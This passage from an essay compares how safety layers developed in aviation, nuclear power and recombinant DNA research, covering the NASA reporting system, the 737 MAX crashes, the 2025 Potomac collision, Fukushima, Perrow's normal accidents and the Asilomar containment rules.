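The NTSB listed the FAA's slowness to act among the contributing factors, because the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms. The FAA would probably have been less ready to reach that conclusion about itself.

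### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The FAA wanted to hear about near misses to help prevent crashes, but it could also fine pilots or suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA recognised that people would therefore hesitate to trust a reporting programme it ran itself. NASA, which has no such powers, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead.

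Anyone in aviation can send NASA a safety report. The reporter's name goes on a strip of the form, and NASA stamps the strip with the time and sends it back without keeping a copy. Analysts then remove any other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports and is not allowed to use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

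The returned strip can also help the pilot who filed the report avoid a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension under four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and the pilot must prove that the report went to NASA within ten days. Pilots who make honest mistakes therefore have a selfish reason to report them promptly.

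By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA admits nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger because it depends on how willing people are to write them.

### Fatal accident rates

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million commercial jet departures between 1959 and 2025. The departure count excludes aircraft built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China.

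| Period | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–2005 | About 550 | About 1.1 |
| 2006–2015 | About 60 | About 0.3 |
| 2016–2025 | 31 | About 0.1 |

The rates are estimates based on an assumed 25 to 30 million departures a year in the last decade, which allows for the pandemic. They are worked backwards from Boeing's finding that departures rose by 22 percent between the last two decades while fatal accidents fell by about half. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent over the same period.

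Boeing's count leaves out the worst accident of 2025, the crash of an Air India 787 that killed 241 of the 242 people on board, because an international study group had not yet assigned it a cause. Including it would raise the decade's accident total only from 31 to 32, but would raise deaths on board in 2025 from 67 to 308. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also includes turboprops and counts 394 deaths in eight fatal accidents that year. It reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, or about 0.18 per million.

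Better engines and navigation would have lowered the accident rate even if nobody had investigated a crash. The fall in flights into terrain is stronger evidence that learning from accidents made flying safer, because it followed a specific fix for that kind of accident.

### Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. According to Boeing, they were the only accidents up to the end of 2025 in which a 737 MAX was damaged beyond repair.

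On both flights a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise this as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and begin correcting it within about four seconds.

The design, certification and training for the Boeing 737 MAX were closer to one layer of safety than three, because they all relied on the assumption that pilots would deal with a false activation of MCAS, its automatic flight-control software. On that assumption, Boeing's designers let MCAS act on a single sensor, and Boeing's safety assessment rated a false activation in normal flight as less than catastrophic. The FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, accepted that rating. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA let pilots of older 737s switch to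 the MAX without simulator training.

In the real failures, several alarms went off at once, and the crews had to work out what was wrong while the software kept pushing the nose down. A US House committee reported in 2020 that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. So Boeing had evidence against the assumption six years before the first crash.

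The Lion Air aircraft also had a near miss the day before it crashed. It had the same fault, but a different crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Their fault report left out some of the most important details, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual based on the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. This still relied on pilots reacting in time. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing changed nothing, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed 132 days after the first. China grounded the plane the next day and the United States two days after that, and the FAA did not allow it back into service until November 2020.

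### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Controllers had reported the danger for years and the FAA had failed to act, whereas in 1974 news of the near miss didn't reach the people who needed it.

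The helicopter was following Route 4, which runs along the Potomac River and passes under the approach to runway 33. Even a helicopter that kept to the east bank and to the route's limit of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. This one was flying above that limit, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) set out the evidence about earlier close encounters around the airport.

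| Evidence | Period | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 in total |
| Emergency commands from collision-avoidance systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Helicopter and airplane within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |
| Helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 a month |

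Pilots filed about 1.5 of these reports a month, compared with 5.6 encounters within 500 feet, so many of the closest encounters probably went unreported. Automatic records don't depend on people choosing to report, but they help only if someone analyzes them, and the FAA had not used the radar data to count close encounters. Another of its systems flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none of the events as a near midair collision.

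The tower's own controllers saw the risk. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and they repeated the advice in later years. The FAA never adopted it, and members of the group could not recall being told why. The group also asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots, but the FAA refused, partly because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

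The FAA removed the section of Route 4 from its charts 44 days after the collision, about a decade after the first proposal to move or close it. In the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the probable cause begins with the route's placement and the FAA's failures to review it and act on recommendations. It also includes the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

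That reliance weakened other layers on the night of the collision. An automatic alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before impact. The controller, who was handling both airplanes and helicopters, asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and, three seconds later, told them to pass behind it. The crew missed part of that instruction because someone in the helicopter had briefly pressed a microphone key. They replied that they had the jet in sight, though they may have been looking at another of the five airplanes approaching in the dark. The response to the alert therefore still depended on the same crew's eyesight. In the jet, a voice warned of traffic, but the system could not order a climb or descent because its designers had disabled such commands near the ground to avoid false alarms.

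The NTSB had long recommended ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. In a simulation of the accident, such a system first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The FAA had told the NTSB in November 2024, two months before the collision, that it would not pursue further requirements at that time.

On 7 December 2026, congressional negotiators announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In and narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The deadline for fitting ADS-B In is 2031, about six years after the collision (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). In the 1970s, airlines had to fit ground proximity warnings within a year of the TWA crash. The new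 requirement covers many more kinds of aircraft, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

### What the loop needs

Aviation produces many small failures for every disaster. Of the 306 jet accidents Boeing counts in the last decade, 275 killed nobody. If investigators could study only the fatal ones, they would have had about three a year to learn from, in a fleet of more than 30,000 jets. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 safety reports a month.

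The loss in each failure is also limited. A crash can kill everyone on board and people on the ground, but it does not spread to other aircraft, so a slow investigation is tolerable. If a flaw causes one crash in every three million flights and airlines make ten million flights a year, about three more crashes will happen if the fix takes a year, and about seven if it takes two. The number of crashes rises steadily with the delay, whereas a harm that spreads can keep doubling.

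Lessons from an accident remain useful because aircraft change slowly. Boeing's list for 2025 includes a 46-year-old 727 and several aircraft aged over 30, so a fix can protect passengers for decades. The 737 MAX was dangerous partly because new software made experience with earlier 737s misleading, while the training rules treated it as much the same aircraft. Incident reports about AI would go out of date sooner because developers replace models far more often.

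Regulators also need the power to ground a fleet. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAX aircraft in March 2019, so they could keep most of their flights running with other models, and the MAX jets stayed grounded until Boeing had fixed them. Stopping a technology is harder if its users have no substitute. It also requires a regulator willing to act on incomplete evidence, which the FAA was unwilling to do after the Lion Air crash.

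## Nuclear power: layers designed before the accident

The engineers who built the first nuclear power stations could not rely on learning from small accidents, as aviators had. They assumed that many people could die if a reactor's core melted and its radioactive material escaped, according to *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. There were also few reactors to learn from. Even in July 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted only 417 in operation, compared with more than 30,000 jets.

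Designers therefore had to imagine accidents. They picked events that could start one, such as a broken cooling pipe, used experience in other industries to estimate how often each would happen, and built defences against it. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers in Idaho also caused a few accidents on purpose, testing experimental reactors to destruction to check that a runaway reaction would shut itself down.

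### The five levels

A nuclear plant must control the chain reaction, cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material. Cooling is the hardest to guarantee because the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If the pumps lose power for long enough, the core melts.

In a typical plant, the radioactive material sits inside ceramic pellets, which are sealed in metal tubes. A steel vessel with walls up to 30 centimetres thick surrounds the tubes, and a concrete containment building with walls at least a metre thick surrounds the vessel. All these barriers can fail if the core overheats. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996) describes five levels of defence that protect them.

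| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Proven materials, thoroughly tested |
| 2 | Correct a fault before it becomes an accident | Automatic limits on reactor power |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling of the core |
| 4 | Limit accidents worse than those | Filtered vents that relieve pressure in the containment |
| 5 | Protect the public after a large release | Evacuation |

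The nuclear regime was partly incremental too, since engineers designed some of its layers after the first serious accident. Early versions of defence in depth generally had three levels. The industry added plans for managing severe accidents and protecting people outside the plant as it studied such accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

INSAG-10 treats the independence of the levels as essential. At Level 3, for example, designers install duplicate safety systems, separate them physically, and use different kinds of equipment so that one manufacturing flaw can't disable them all. A plant is also not supposed to keep running without one level just because the others work.

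### How an event tree works

Engineers estimate the chance of core damage with event trees. A tree starts with something going wrong and splits at each safeguard into one branch where it works and one where it fails. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at the end of that path.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start 5 percent of the time. If both fail, staff have a 90 percent chance of restoring power before the core is damaged.

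| After losing grid power | Result | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | Safe | 0.05 × 0.9975 | Once in 20 years |
| Both fail, staff restore power | Safe | 0.05 × 0.0025 × 0.9 | Once in 8,900 years |
| Both fail, staff are too late | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.0025 × 0.1 | Once in 80,000 years |

Analysts draw such a tree for every starting event they can think of and add up the frequencies of the branches that end in core damage. The total is the core-damage frequency.

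A great advantage of this method is that it calculates a very small probability from larger ones that people can check. Nobody can watch a plant for 80,000 years, but a few hundred test starts will show whether a generator fails one time in twenty. The IAEA similarly notes that with several independent levels, each part needs only moderate reliability, so people can observe how often it fails.

The result is much less trustworthy if the failures are linked. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, core damage happens once in 28,000 years instead of 80,000. If once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the grid, disables both generators and keeps staff from restoring power, such floods alone cause core damage 80 times as often as the failures in the original tree. INSAG-10 acknowledges that common causes, outside hazards and the quality of an organisation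 are hard to express as probabilities.

### Damaged cores so far

US regulators require reactor designs to have a calculated core-damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. The World Nuclear Association puts the frequency at about once in a million years for the best plants now operating and almost once in 10 million years for those likely to be built in the next decade.

The world's power reactors had accumulated 20,551 reactor-years of operation by mid-January 2026, according to the IAEA. With about 416 reactors operating, the total would have reached roughly 20,900 by December. The observed accident rate depends on which events one counts.

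| What to count | Number | Reactor-years for each |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 7,000 |
| Cores badly damaged in those accidents | 5 | 4,200 |
| The same, plus partial melts at Greifswald 5 and Fermi 1 | 7 | 3,000 |

The accident at Fermi 1, in Michigan, embarrassingly repeated almost every key aspect of one at a California reactor seven years earlier (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*).

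Critics have published much higher rates. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, quotes the Chinese physicist He Zuoxiu's figure of 23 core melts in 14,767 reactor-years, or one every 642 reactor-years. This is probably too high. Many of the other known core melts happened in military or experimental reactors, and counting those accidents without the reactors' years of operation inflates the rate.

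For comparison with the calculations, Fukushima is best counted as one accident, because one flood damaged all three cores there. That makes three accidents in total. With so few, the record is compatible with a true average anywhere from about one in 2,400 reactor-years to one in 34,000, if accidents happen at random. A rate of one in 10,000 would have produced two accidents on average, so three is unremarkable. At one in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be only about 0.1 percent, so the fleet as a whole has almost certainly been less safe than that.

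The record can't confirm or refute the figures for the newest plants. If each of the world's 417 reactors damaged its core once in a million years, there would be one such accident every 2,400 years on average. A single accident can also change the estimated risk a great deal. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* cites an assessment in which Fukushima raised the near-term risk by as much as 30 years of improvements had lowered it.

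### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's connection to the grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site, including the basements that held most of the generators, batteries and electrical switchboards.

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
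| 1 | The plant's design allowed for waves of about 6 metres, and the tsunami reached about 14 |
| 2 | Control rooms lost lights and most of their instruments |
| 3 | Only one of 13 diesel generators remained usable, and the pumps that carried heat to the sea stopped |
| 4 | Workers had to open vents by hand in the dark and inject water with fire engines |
| 5 | The emergency centre, 5 kilometres away, lost power and communications, and staff later abandoned it |

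The three cores largely melted within two or three days. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in several buildings, including reactor 4's, which had no fuel in its core. The gas there had probably come from reactor 3 through exhaust pipes that the two reactors shared.

The generator that survived, which kept reactors 5 and 6 safe, stood higher than most of the others and was cooled by air instead of seawater. Separation and variety therefore worked where the plant had them, and a few more generators on high ground might have prevented the disaster.

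INSAG-10 had warned 15 years earlier that a flood could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it, but it also gave a severe flood as an example of an "extremely unlikely event". In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, and managers commissioned further study instead of building defences. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it was poorly placed to force TEPCO to act.

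The World Nuclear Association reports no deaths from radioactivity at Fukushima, although the Japanese government has since accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as related to radiation. The evacuation was far deadlier. Authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, many among elderly people who left hospitals and care homes. A slower or smaller evacuation would probably have killed fewer people, but officials did not know how much radiation would escape.

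Engineers at the French power company EDF concluded that the Fukushima accident "confirmed the merits" of defence in depth (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud 2017, in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*). The accident does support the principle that levels should be independent. But defenders of the concept could say that almost any accident confirms it, by arguing that people applied it badly. It is more worrying that a regime with five levels on paper, in a rich country with a long history of tsunamis, had so little protection against one.

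### Operators and institutions

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do. A colleague who arrived about two hours later worked out the problem. About half the core melted, but the containment held.

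Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and nothing melted. Nobody clearly warned the crew at Three Mile Island. The same failure to pass on a warning had preceded the TWA crash of 1974, and the nuclear industry responded in a similar way to aviation, by founding an institute to inspect plants and share their experience.

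The Chernobyl accident of 1986 began during a test meant to improve a safety layer. Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps until the diesel generators took over, and operators disabled several safety systems to run the test. The reactor had no full containment building, and its control rods could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody had properly explained it to the operators. Two people died at once and 28 more died of radiation poisoning within three months. Better operators might have prevented the explosion, but they could not have known what the rods might do unless officials were willing to share bad news.

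### When safeguards get in each other's way

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies, including nuclear plants, will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains these two properties. Small failures in a complex system can interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and a tightly coupled system has no slack to stop one failure from leading to the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can at least understand why it fails.

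On this view, an extra safeguard can be harmful because it is one more part that can fail and interact with the rest. Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island, including one in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures if it had happened by itself.

Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) gives many examples of such interference. Insulation protects workers from hot pipes but hides cracks in them. Security checks delayed experts on their way into Three Mile Island. Filling a containment building with nitrogen prevents hydrogen from burning, but workers then need breathing equipment to enter, so they inspect less. Regulators also required snubbers, which hold pipes still in an earthquake, and an inspector complained that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000". Snubbers make the pipes rigid, which increases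 the stress on them every time the reactor heats up or cools down. This happens far more often than earthquakes.

These examples show that planners have to subtract the harm a safeguard does from the good, but not that the harm is usually greater. Perrow's theory explains only one of the three major accidents well. Perrow did not regard Chernobyl as a system accident, because people there had made large, avoidable mistakes, and much the same is true of Fukushima. Reactors may also be less tightly coupled than the theory suggests. INSAG-10 notes that most severe accidents take a substantial time before core damage becomes unavoidable, which gives staff a chance to intervene. The systems engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same kind of accident as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage the danger, according to Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019).

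### Do more guards make a plant safer?

Perrow's argument is mostly about machines. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a related argument about people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warned against simply adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An extra guard might be working for terrorists. Guards may also pay less attention if they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

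Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the outcome depends on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with milder assumptions. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each addition takes 15 points off everyone | Each addition makes everyone 15 percent less effective | Each addition makes everyone 5 percent less effective |
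|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's assumption, a third guard makes the site slightly less secure and a sixth makes it defenceless. Bunn thought this implausible, since many facilities employ far more than six guards. Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. Bunn also had no data on how strong these effects are, and recommended measuring them in exercises with mock attackers.

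Researchers on high-reliability organisations are more hopeful about people. Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and colleagues studied groups that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as the crews of aircraft carriers. They found that these groups train constantly, pay attention to small errors, and are willing to let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier, even junior sailors can stop a landing if they see a hazard. This addresses one of Perrow's main worries, that tightly coupled systems need central control while complex ones need decisions by the people closest to the problem.

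Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's fitted better. Training was often ineffective, and organisations protected their own interests instead of learning. The hopeful studies also share a weakness with Crawford's list of safe technologies, because the researchers chose organisations that were already doing well. They show that an organisation can run a dangerous system reliably, but not that an ordinary company can do so for decades.

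### Deaths and costs

Despite these accidents, nuclear power has killed very few people per unit of electricity produced. Hannah Ritchie of the research site Our World in Data has compiled estimates that count deaths from both accidents and air pollution.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
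| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes deaths from the Fukushima evacuation, but it depends on assumptions about Chernobyl, where estimates of eventual cancer deaths run as high as 60,000. Nuclear plants have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would add 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, about a fifth of the figure for gas.

Safety rules can therefore cause deaths if they make utilities burn coal instead. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At the rate in the table, generating that much from coal would kill nearly 200 people a year, though fewer at a modern plant with good filters.

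The engineer Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* that regulation made nuclear power too expensive to compete. He particularly blames the principle that radiation risks should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which INSAG-10 also applies to severe accidents. The principle sets no fixed point at which a plant is safe enough, so whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, regulators can decide that a further precaution is reasonable.

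The evidence on costs is mixed. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in 2016 that construction costs had risen steeply in the United States, risen more slowly in France and fallen in South Korea. All three countries used layered defences, so the layers alone can't explain the American increase. Critics replied that the comparison left out interest during construction and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that most of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, rather than equipment and materials.

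That finding doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because changing the rules halfway through construction creates those same costs. Engineers have to redo drawings while thousands of workers wait and interest accumulates on the loans. After Three Mile Island, US regulators imposed new requirements on dozens of unfinished plants. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity also hurt these projects, but the timing of the rules probably did more damage than the number of safety layers.

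## Recombinant DNA: strict limits first, relaxed with evidence

The rules on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, began strict and loosened within a few years, whereas nuclear safety rules mostly grew stricter over time. Biologists proposed the first recombinant DNA rules before any accident happened and without knowing whether the danger was real.

A typical experiment uses a plasmid, a small loop of DNA found in bacteria. The researcher cuts the loop open with an enzyme, inserts a piece of DNA from another species, and puts the enlarged loop into a bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides. The bacterium usually gains one gene or less on top of the thousands it already has, according to Talbot in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Biologists worried that even one wrong gene might make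 a harmless bacterium dangerous.

### The halt and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put off the *E. coli* step. Fredrickson, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such research, describes the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

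A new enzyme soon made joining DNA much easier. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain lacked, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The request had no legal force, but biologists complied. About 150 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to resume the work.

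Many of them knew little about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked one panel who among them had experience with organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had supported the halt, now wanted to end it without the panel's strict categories. On the third evening a lawyer described the lawsuits that scientists might face after an accident, which made them more eager to agree on their own rules. The next morning an overwhelming majority voted to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the full provisional statement.

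### Two kinds of containment

Berg and four colleagues set out the agreement in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its main principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. The table lists some of the pairings.

| Estimated risk | Physical safeguards added at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature |
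| Low | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves; low air pressure, so that air flows into the room | Putting random pieces of mammalian DNA into weakened bacteria |
| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful drug |
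| Too high for the time being | None that the participants thought adequate | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

NIH later defined four similar levels of laboratory, P1 to P4. In a P4 laboratory, researchers worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. One of the first was a trailer behind a barbed-wire fence at NIH. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes the trailer as the site for planned "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses.

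Biological containment means using an organism that can't live outside the laboratory. Most researchers used *E. coli* K-12, a strain that had spent about fifty years in laboratories. For riskier work, NIH required versions weakened in ways such as needing a nutrient that is scarce in nature, or dying in sunlight or on contact with bile. The first of the two stricter grades required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory.

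Even if only one cell in 100 million can survive outside the laboratory, a culture can contain many such cells. A dense culture holds about a billion cells per millilitre, so a 10-millilitre tube would contain about 100 cells able to survive. If an accident let one cell in a thousand out of the building, the expected number of survivors outside would be 0.1. For a 10-litre culture, it would be 100. This helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar deferred experiments on more than 10 litres if the product might be harmful.

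Multiplying the two figures is justified only if the layers fail independently, and there was good reason to expect they mostly would. Physical containment fails because of a torn glove, a faulty filter or a careless worker. Biological containment fails if the bacteria mutate or pass the foreign DNA to a hardier strain. A torn glove, for example, doesn't make the bacteria more able to survive without the nutrient they need.

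The layers did share one weakness, because researchers chose both from the same estimate of risk. If they wrongly rated an experiment as low-risk, they would use an ordinary laboratory and an ordinary host, and both layers would be too weak. The Asilomar statement also allowed researchers to relax physical containment as better hosts became available, so overestimating a host's safety could weaken physical containment too. The statement therefore insisted that researchers test "disarmed" bacteria rigorously before relying on them.

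### Grants, committees and a city council

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines were not law, but a university that ignored them could lose its NIH funding. Each university needed a biosafety committee to oversee the work, and a national committee advised NIH on the rules.

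Fredrickson preferred guidelines to legislation partly because NIH could revise them more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also regulate it. The FAA had a similar conflict of interest in aviation. NIH's national committee at first had 14 members, all scientists. By the end of 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. By then, each university committee also had to include two outsiders.

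Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Private companies therefore remained free to ignore the guidelines, though many joined a voluntary scheme that NIH set up for them in 1980.

The most independent check came from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci read a newspaper article about a planned P3 laboratory at Harvard and called public hearings. The city council imposed a moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The city's 1977 ordinance also banned P4 work. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes the board's view that its broad membership kept sympathy for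 scientists' careers and funding out of the decision.

Strict local rules moved some of the work elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays, used Britain's biological warfare laboratories at Porton Down for important gene-cloning experiments. But Gilbert's company, Biogen, later chose Cambridge for its US laboratory, partly because neighbouring towns had not yet settled their rules and might impose worse ones.

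The city's layer was also weaker than it looked. When Biogen enquired about a site in 1980, it emerged that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. The committee that enforced them had already lost too many members to act. The city passed a new ordinance in 1981. The following year a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from the sewers. Biogen said the organism was not dangerous.

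### Testing the danger

The experiments that scientists at Asilomar wanted to restrict were also the ones most likely to show whether the restrictions were necessary. At first they relied on what was already known about the host, K-12. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. People at Asilomar had made similar arguments, but Fredrickson thinks the debate there moved too fast for anyone to consider them properly.

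Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH tested the danger directly and published the results in 1979. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. Infected mice make antibodies, so a blood test can reveal infection even in mice that look healthy. The researchers inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid, put the plasmid into weakened K-12, and gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice.

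The viral DNA could still infect mice when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it. Some mice also became infected after injections of a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, probably because a mouse cell can recover a complete viral genome from a double copy. Even then, the recombinant material was far less infectious than polyoma virus. The experiments showed that putting a dangerous virus's DNA into bacteria had made it much safer in this case, and that its ability to infect depended on the form of the DNA.

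The historian Susan Wright later found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which virologists planned these tests. According to a column in Grist, they chose weakened bacteria even though a hardier strain would have made a better scientific test, because they feared public controversy and regulation of their own work. One of them called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column adds that some animals developed tumours. Martin, Rowe and colleagues published both their mouse experiments and their tumour tests in hamsters in *Science*, contrary to the column's claim that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal.

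A more serious criticism concerns the choice of bacteria. Testing a weakened strain is a reasonable way to find out whether researchers can use that strain safely, but it can't show that recombinant DNA is safe in every host. The claim reportedly made at a 1979 NIH press conference, that the research was "perfectly safe", went much too far. Testing one mouse virus also reveals little about other hazards, such as a toxin gene that works inside the bacterium.

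### Loosening the rules

NIH made its first large revision in December 1978. The Falmouth consensus and the lack of accidents mattered more to it than the polyoma results, which appeared in print a few months later and so can't have been its main published basis. NIH had put out a 136-page proposal in July 1978, mailed it to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The final version lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous.

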